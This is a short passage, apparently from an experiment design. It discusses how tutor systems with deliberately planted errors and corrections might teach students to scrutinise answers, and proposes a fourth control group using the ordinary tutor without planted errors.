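The corrections may themselves teach scrutiny, because they show students the errors they missed. All three groups get the same corrections, so the comparison between them stays fair, but the corrections make the "ordinary" tutor less typical. A fourth group could use the ordinary tutor with no planted errors and take only the tests at the beginning and end. If the third group judged the other system's answers better than the fourth did, the planted errors and their corrections would have taught students something even without warnings.
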